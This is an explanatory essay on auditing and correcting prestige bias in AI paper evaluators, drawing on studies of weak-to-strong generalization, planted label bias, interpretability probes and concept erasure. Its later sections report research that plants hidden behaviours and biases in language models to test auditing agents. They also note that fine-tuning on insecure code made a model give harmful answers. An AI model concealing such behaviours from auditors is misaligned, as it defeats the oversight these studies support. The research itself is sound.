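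Li and colleagues then trained two models on interview outcomes instead of the recruiters' choices. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model gave a bonus to people with unusual backgrounds, about whom it was less certain:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 15% with an uncertainty of 8. Their scores are about 24 and 31, so the second gets the interview. The result goes into the training data, which reduces the model's uncertainty about similar applicants.

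| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of applicants selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of selected applicants the company would hire | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Both models chose far better than the recruiters by this measure, but the standard one more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected. It had learned only from people whom recruiters had already chosen to interview, and it was not designed to explore beyond them. The exploring model did almost as well on hiring while selecting a much more varied group. Part of its exploration bonus came from race, which was one of the inputs. Without race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, its share of Black and Hispanic applicants fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share.

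These results come from past records, and the company did not use the models. The estimates for applicants without interviews assume that they would have done as well as similar people who had one. The exploring model could learn only from applicants the recruiters had actually interviewed. The second measure is a decision by the company's managers, who may share some of the recruiters' biases. Job performance would be a better criterion, but only 296 people had performance ratings. Among them, the recruiters' preferences had, if anything, a negative relation to performance, while the relation for the two models was mostly positive but weak.

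A conference could explore in the same way by giving a full human review to some papers that its evaluator scored low but with little confidence. Reviewers would spend some time on weak papers, but the conference would find out whether the evaluator was rejecting good work of an unfamiliar kind.

### What an auditor has to assume

Any second measure of quality is still only a proxy for it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) treats this as a problem of construct validity. A construct is a property that people can't observe directly, such as health need or the quality of a paper, and validity is how well a measure captures it. The paper describes seven aspects of validity, several of which bear directly on the choice of a second measure. Content validity concerns whether a measure covers the whole property. A search for errors, for example, covers soundness but not importance.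 Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same property. That agreement can be misleading if the measures all reflect standing, as the example of measures that share an advantage showed. Discriminant validity addresses this weakness, and *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises it as the question "What else is the measurement capturing?"

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for making the assumptions behind a proxy label explicit. It covers, among other problems, labels that measure the outcome badly, outcomes that exist only for some cases, and decisions that change the outcome. Citations to rejected papers have all three problems. They partly measure fame, they are hard to trace for work that never reappeared, and the rejection may have reduced them by delaying the paper or sending it to a less visible venue.

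An auditor who finds that low-status papers are better than high-status papers with the same score must therefore assume that the criterion measures the quality the evaluator is supposed to judge, and that it doesn't favour low-status papers for some other reason. If some papers lack outcomes, the auditor must also assume that they resemble the papers with outcomes, at least among papers with the same score.

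A sceptic might object that standing affects every available criterion, so an audit merely replaces one biased measure with another. But the criteria do not all have the same bias, and a result that goes against a criterion's usual bias is hard to dismiss. Suppose an audit produced these invented results for papers with equal scores:

| Criterion | Low-status papers compared with high-status ones | Usual bias of the criterion |
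|---|---|---|
| Citations | 10% fewer | Towards famous authors |
| Re-review by blinded experts | 8 points more often judged sound | Slightly towards famous authors |
| The same search for errors in every paper | A quarter fewer serious errors | Perhaps towards simpler studies |

The three criteria disagree, but their results can all be explained if the evaluator underrates low-status papers and readers cite famous authors more. If the evaluator were fair, the experts would have to be favouring obscure authors, when they usually favour famous ones. The error search is less convincing on its own, because obscure groups may run more small studies, which have less room for error. The auditor could check this by comparing studies of similar size.

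If all three criteria had favoured the famous institutions, the audit would have been much less conclusive. Those institutions might have produced better papers than the evaluator recognised, or the experts, the readers and the error search might all have been biased towards a familiar kind of work.

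## Experiments with a known bias planted in the labels

An auditor of a real evaluator never knows the true quality of the papers and has to rely on other imperfect measures. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with labels they treat as correct and adding an error themselves. They then know which labels are wrong and why, so they can check whether a model copies the error, whether an audit finds it and whether a correction removes it.

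### When models copy the errors in their labels

The best-known experiments on copying come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure is

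share of the gap recovered = (*L* − *S*) ÷ (*C* − *S*)

*S* is the small model's accuracy, *L* is the larger model's accuracy after learning from the small one, and *C* is the larger model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the larger model has recovered half the gap between *S* and *C*, whereas it would recover none of it by copying every mistake the small model makes.

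On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people preferred, the larger models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Of the three kinds of task studied, this one is the closest to evaluating papers.

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error in the labels, which is still informative even though these models are now several generations old. The first three rows of the table compare sets of labels with the same share of mistakes.

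| Errors in the labels | Result for the larger model |
|---|---|
| Random | Much more accurate than its labels |
| Those of a simpler model that used some of the larger model's own features | Hardly more accurate than its labels |
| On the longest questions | Learned the errors quickly |
| The small model's usual errors, with its answer written into each question | Recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% normally |

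A model copies errors when something in its input shows where they are, as a status cue does for status bias.

More capable models copied fewer of the small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human mistakes, because models learn from human writing how people judge things but get no comparable training on small models' errors. People often write about prestige, for example.

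Longer training also led to more copying. When the small model was much weaker, the larger model's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses a theoretical analysis to advise against long training on weak labels.

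One remedy was to reward the larger model for keeping its confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher, this raised the share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The remedy would help a paper evaluator only if the model's own judgments were less biased than the committee's, and the name-swap audits found that general models are often biased too.

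Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied biased data more directly in a later paper, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, which looks at misleading patterns such as cows usually appearing in pastures and camels in deserts. In their theory, the stronger model always outperforms its teacher, given enough examples, if unusual cases are equally common in the data that each learns from. If they are not, the stronger model may fail to improve however many examples it gets. This mismatch could arise if a committee used to papers from large laboratories labelled a more varied set. Retraining the stronger model on the examples it was most confident about helped across ten pairs of models, but a model that outperforms a biased teacher can still be biased.

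*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, training on biased labels does not lead to the right answer even with unlimited data. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing a supervisor by what the student model inherits from it instead of by its accuracy. For an AI evaluator, this could mean training on the decisions of an erratic committee instead of those of a more accurate committee with a consistent bias.

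### Measured doses of bias

Isley and colleagues also planted a bias in their admissions data. They treated the office's real scores as correct, then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by the same average amount. That amount ranged from 0 to 2.5 points, so the planted gap between men and women was up to 5 points. After training models on the altered scores, they again changed only the signs of gender and compared the predictions. By their formula, with positive numbers favouring men,

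gap in the model's scores = −0.64 + 0.91 × planted gap

The measured gaps broadly followed this line. A planted gap of 5 points would give the model a gap of about 3.9 points, so the model inherits most of the bias. The −0.64 is the model's slight preference for women before anyone planted a bias.

An audit could miss the planted bias if these two effects cancelled. At a planted gap of 0.7 points, the formula gives a gap of zero, and an auditor who swapped the signs of gender would find nothing wrong. The exact point at which the effects cancel is uncertain because the estimate of −0.64 has a margin of 0.56 either way. An auditor could also blame biased labels for a gap that has another cause. Isley and colleagues suggest that Amazon's recruiting tool may have marked down the word "women's" because its inputs left out relevant qualifications, not because past hiring was biased.

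Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, planted increasing amounts of gender bias in the data used to train reward models. In their task, a chatbot recommends either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. When the original preference went against the stereotype, they reversed it with a chosen probability. They trained reward models on the altered preferences, then used these models to choose answers for training the chatbot.

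With a standard reward model, the chatbot recommended the stereotyped job more often as the planted bias increased. It also began to recommend films along gender lines, although the planted bias concerned only jobs. A bias learned from one kind of decision can therefore affect another kind.

A different kind of reward model passed on very little of the bias. It scored each answer on a rubric of written criteria and learned only how much weight to give each one. One criterion measured whether the recommendation would change with the person's gender, but not which gender benefited, so no weight on it could favour the stereotype. Isley and colleagues had used a similar method for admissions, with hundreds of criteria, and it selected better qualified and more balanced groups of students than the standard method did.

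A rubric blocks only the biases that its criteria can't express. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still learn a preference through criteria that correlate with it. For example, a model that scores papers with a rubric could learn a committee's preference for rich laboratories by giving extra weight to the thoroughness of the experiments.

### Correct answers inside a biased model

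A model that gives biased answers may still contain the information needed for better ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, for example, they trained the models to accept a sum in a "Bob" question only if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models, using 12 sets of questions.

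They then trained linear probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested them on hard ones that mentioned Bob. A linear probe predicts some property of a text from a weighted sum of the numbers that a language model uses to represent the text internally. The best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap between the systematic mistakes and correct answers. Probes worked best in the middle layers of the models. In layers closer to the output, they sometimes reproduced the mistakes.

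This suggests that an evaluator trained on a biased committee's decisions might contain a fairer assessment than the one it gives. But these models were trained on correct labels whenever Alice appeared, and the probes needed correct labels too. A conference's record has no equivalent of Alice, because the same biases may affect every decision in it.

Papers re-reviewed by blinded experts could partly fill that gap. Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on an ordinary large model and 78% accurate on one first fine-tuned on a weak model's labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract. A developer could train an evaluator on many past decisions and then fit a probe to a smaller set of re-reviewed papers.

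### Two classifiers with the same answers

Suppose a set of biographies includes only male professors and female nurses. A classifier that recognises professions and one that recognises gender would both label every biography correctly, including held-out biographies of the same kind. They would differ only on female professors and male nurses. Underspecified models can perform equally well on held-out data in the same way.

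In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on such biographies and then changed what it relied on, without showing it any labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. The classifier used the internal numbers of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Most of these numbers have no clear meaning on their own, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. People can often recognise what a feature responds to.

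They estimated how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects. After looking at the texts that activated each one, they judged 55 of these features to be irrelevant to profession. Some of the 55 promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. They set all 55 to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biographies. The test used equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

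| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the third column, 50% means no connection with gender. The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Removing the features fixed most of the problem, and the retrained version did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

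The method requires a person to judge which features are irrelevant. That is fairly easy for gender and profession, but much harder when the model evaluates papers. A feature that responds to large experiments could reflect strong evidence, a rich laboratory or both. Marks and colleagues could also check their judgments against known professions in a balanced test set, but nobody has a set of papers whose quality is known. The autoencoders failed to capture 1–15% of the variation in the model's internal numbers, and a preference could remain there.

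### Information a model contains and information it uses

A simpler approach is to train a probe to detect prestige. Suppose a probe can tell from an evaluator's internal numbers whether a paper comes from a top-50 university, and is right 85% of the time. The evaluator then contains information about prestige, but its score may not depend on it. An evaluator could represent one paper's evidence as 7 and its prestige as 3, and calculate

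score = 2 × evidence + 0 × prestige

A probe would find the prestige value easily, although changing it would never affect the score.

The admissions experiment shows the same distinction with real data. Isley and colleagues trained every model on the same numerical summaries of the applications, which revealed gender almost perfectly. Yet the models ranged from slightly favouring women to strongly favouring men, depending on how much bias was in the labels. For models that use a weighted sum, the gap is the sum of each internal feature's weight times the change in that feature when the signs of gender change. A probe can reveal these changes, but not the weights.

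An auditor has to change the internal representation of prestige and see whether the score changes to find out whether the score uses prestige. Karvonen and Marks did this kind of test on hiring models, for race and gender, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). When their prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants. Neutralising the internal directions associated with race and gender cut the gaps to below 2.5 points and largely preserved the models' other abilities.

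Such changes may not work with every prompt. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) studied invented admissions and hiring decisions and found limited evidence that a representation of race identified with one prompt format also worked with another. An auditor would have to repeat the test with the documents and instructions that the evaluator will receive.

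Even if changing the prestige direction changes the score, the committee wasn't necessarily biased. The evaluator may use prestige as a substitute for aspects of quality it can't detect, as in the theory of biased labels.

### What erasure can delete

Concept erasure removes information about a chosen attribute from a model's internal representation. The method in *LEACE* (2023) removes the representation's linear relationship with the attribute while changing the representation as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that when the attribute has two values, such as high and low status, the method removes at most one direction. More complicated traces of status can remain.

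When the status of every paper is known, the version of the formula for a single internal number and two groups is

new value = old value − difference between group averages × (status − average status)

Status is 1 for high-status papers and 0 for others. Suppose half the papers are high-status, and the evaluator's internal measure of soundness averages 60 for them and 50 for the rest. Erasure subtracts 5 from the measure for each high-status paper and adds 5 for each of the others, so both groups average 55.

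This is the right correction if favouritism caused the whole 10-point gap. But suppose high-status papers really are 6 points sounder on average and favouritism adds only 4. Erasure then removes the real difference along with the favouritism, so a low-status paper scores 6 points higher than an equally sound high-status one. Isley and colleagues raise the same objection to a related method, which forces the groups' average scores to match and so can penalise qualified applicants.

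*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also describes SPLINCE, a method that removes the attribute while preserving the representation's overall relationship with the task label. This could protect useful information if the labels were correct, but when the label is a biased acceptance decision, the preserved relationship may include some of the committee's favouritism.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that developers should remove the misleading correlation and keep the underlying information. They fine-tune a model normally and find the direction in which its weights changed most. Then they start again from the original model and block new changes in that direction, which preserves whatever the model already contained.

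In one test, fine-tuning a model on financial advice from Reddit that had a right-wing slant also moved its answers on unrelated political topics to the right. The method cut this shift by more than half and improved the financial advice. In another test, fine-tuning on insecure code made a model give harmful answers to general questions. The method eliminated those answers while keeping 98% of the performance gained on the coding task.

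These results depend on three assumptions. The unwanted influence must push the model in a consistent direction across the training examples, the real task must have many different parts, and the misleading connection must be surprising to the original model. Prestige probably violates the third, because general models already associate famous universities with success, as Howell and colleagues found with invented CVs. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note that their guarantee fails when a connection is natural. Favouritism may also violate the first, by affecting an evaluator through many separate cues rather than one main direction.

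### Corrections during training

Other methods change the training objective instead of the model's internals. An invented example shows why this can work. Half of 1,000 papers come from high-status institutions, and each half includes 200 good papers. A committee accepts all the good high-status papers and no weak ones, but it overlooks a random 60% of the good low-status papers and so accepts only 80 of them.

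An evaluator that can see status will match this record best by rejecting every low-status paper, since even the good ones were more often rejected than accepted. If the developer imposes a rule called equal opportunity, the evaluator has to accept the same share of each group's previously accepted papers. It must then treat good papers from both groups alike, and accepting them all fits the record better than rejecting them all.

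| Evaluator | Agreement with the record | Correct by true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit without the rule | 92% | 80% |
| Best fit with the rule | 88% | 100% |

Blum and Stangl (2020) proved that this rule can recover the best possible classifier under certain kinds of bias. It works here because the 80 accepted papers are a random sample of the 200 good ones, so they still show how the evaluator treats good low-status papers. Wick and colleagues (2019) used simulated data with planted bias to show that a fairness rule can appear to reduce accuracy simply because the test labels are biased too. In the table, the rule lowers agreement with the record by 4 percentage points but raises real accuracy by 20.

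Jiang and Nachum (2020) proposed giving some training examples more weight. Their method assumes that the recorded labels are as close to the fair ones as the bias allows, in a specific mathematical sense. If the goal is equal acceptance rates, this means assuming that bias multiplied each group's odds of acceptance by a constant factor. Isley and colleagues warn that such strong assumptions may not hold in practice.

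Equalizing acceptance rates can go wrong, as the two committees from the theory of biased labels show. Both accept 50% of high-status papers and 30% of low-status ones. The first gives high-status papers a bonus, although the two groups are equally good. The second is fair, but 60% of its high-status papers are good, compared with 20% of its low-status ones. Counting every accepted low-status paper as two and a third papers raises that group's acceptance rate to 50% in both records, although only the first committee was biased.

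| Acceptance rate a model would learn | High status | Low status, before reweighting | Low status, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased committee, good papers | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| Biased committee, weak papers | 30% | 10% | 21% |
| Fair committee, good papers | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| Fair committee, weak papers | 20% | 20% | 37% |

Reweighting removes most of the unfairness for the biased committee, but not all, because a 20-point bonus is not quite the kind of bias the method assumes. For the fair committee, the same weights create a bias in favour of low-status papers.

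Equal opportunity has a similar problem. The fair committee accepts some weak papers by chance, and these make up a larger share of its low-status acceptances. An evaluator with perfect judgment would therefore accept 84% of the high-status papers that the committee had accepted but only 47% of the low-status ones, which would violate the rule. Blum and Stangl's guarantee depends on good cases being equally common in both groups, which isn't true when status improves the work.

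The rule would also exclude the perfect evaluator for the biased committee, where the figures are 64% and 80%. That committee's bonus lets in weak high-status papers and keeps out good low-status ones, so the accepted papers from the two groups are not comparable samples of good work. Before choosing a correction, a developer needs to estimate how much the groups differ in quality and how the committee treated both good and weak papers. Independent judgments of a sample of accepted and rejected papers could provide these estimates.

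### Whether audits find what researchers plant

Researchers also plant behaviours in models to test auditing tools. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with hidden behaviours, along with an AI agent that investigates them. The agent did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model and read its answers, especially when other models wrote a wide variety of prompts. Tools that inspected the model's internals sometimes helped, but a tool that worked well alone did not always improve the agent's results.

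Models trained on documents describing the planted behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. Past accept and reject decisions are examples, so paper evaluators trained on them may also be harder to audit.

Planting can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models before using them. To pass, a model had to show the intended behaviour in more than half its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven passed. If an audit of one of the other six had found nothing, the reason might have been the failed planting rather than a fault in the auditing tool.

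Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases closer to an evaluator's. They trained medical models to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients and choose low doses for Asian patients. They compared cases with and without the intended trait to check that each bias depended on it.

Wang and colleagues found that an auditor's success partly depended on how much the training had damaged the model's other abilities. In an older set of models built to follow hidden decision rules, the original training had reduced conversational quality to about 86% of the starting model's. When they retrained those models more gently, one inspection tool improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Careless training can also make an audit too easy by leaving obvious traces inside a model.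 A tool's success rate on planted biases therefore depends on how the bias was planted as well as on the tool.

### How planted errors differ from institutional bias

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will also help find natural ones. Institutional bias differs from most planted errors in ways that should make it harder to find.

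Planted biases can be much larger than the gaps found in real decisions. To pass the screening test, the seven *AuditBench* models had to show their behaviour at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model. The prestige gap among borderline papers at ICLR 2026 was about 3 points. Smaller gaps require far more cases to detect. With acceptance rates near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference requires about 95 cases in each group, while a 3-point difference requires about 4,360.

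Institutional bias is also more diffuse than the bias planted by Isley and colleagues, who added the same average bonus to every man's score, whatever the application said. A committee's preference for prestigious authors may depend on the reviewer, the subject and how close the paper is to the threshold. It can also work through many features at once, so removing any one of them might have little effect.

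In real decisions, standing carries some information about quality, and this is the hardest difference to reproduce in an experiment. A planted error is wrong by design, so removing it brings the labels closer to the original ones, whereas removing every effect of standing from real decisions could make an evaluator less accurate. The original labels in these experiments may also be biased, as Isley and colleagues acknowledged about the admissions scores they treated as correct.

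A more realistic experiment could start with papers that blinded experts had judged, in a field where high-status papers are better on average. Researchers would simulate a committee's decisions from those judgments and add a bonus of about 3 percentage points for borderline papers, based on several cues that are also related to quality. An audit would then have to detect the bonus and separate it from the real difference in quality.
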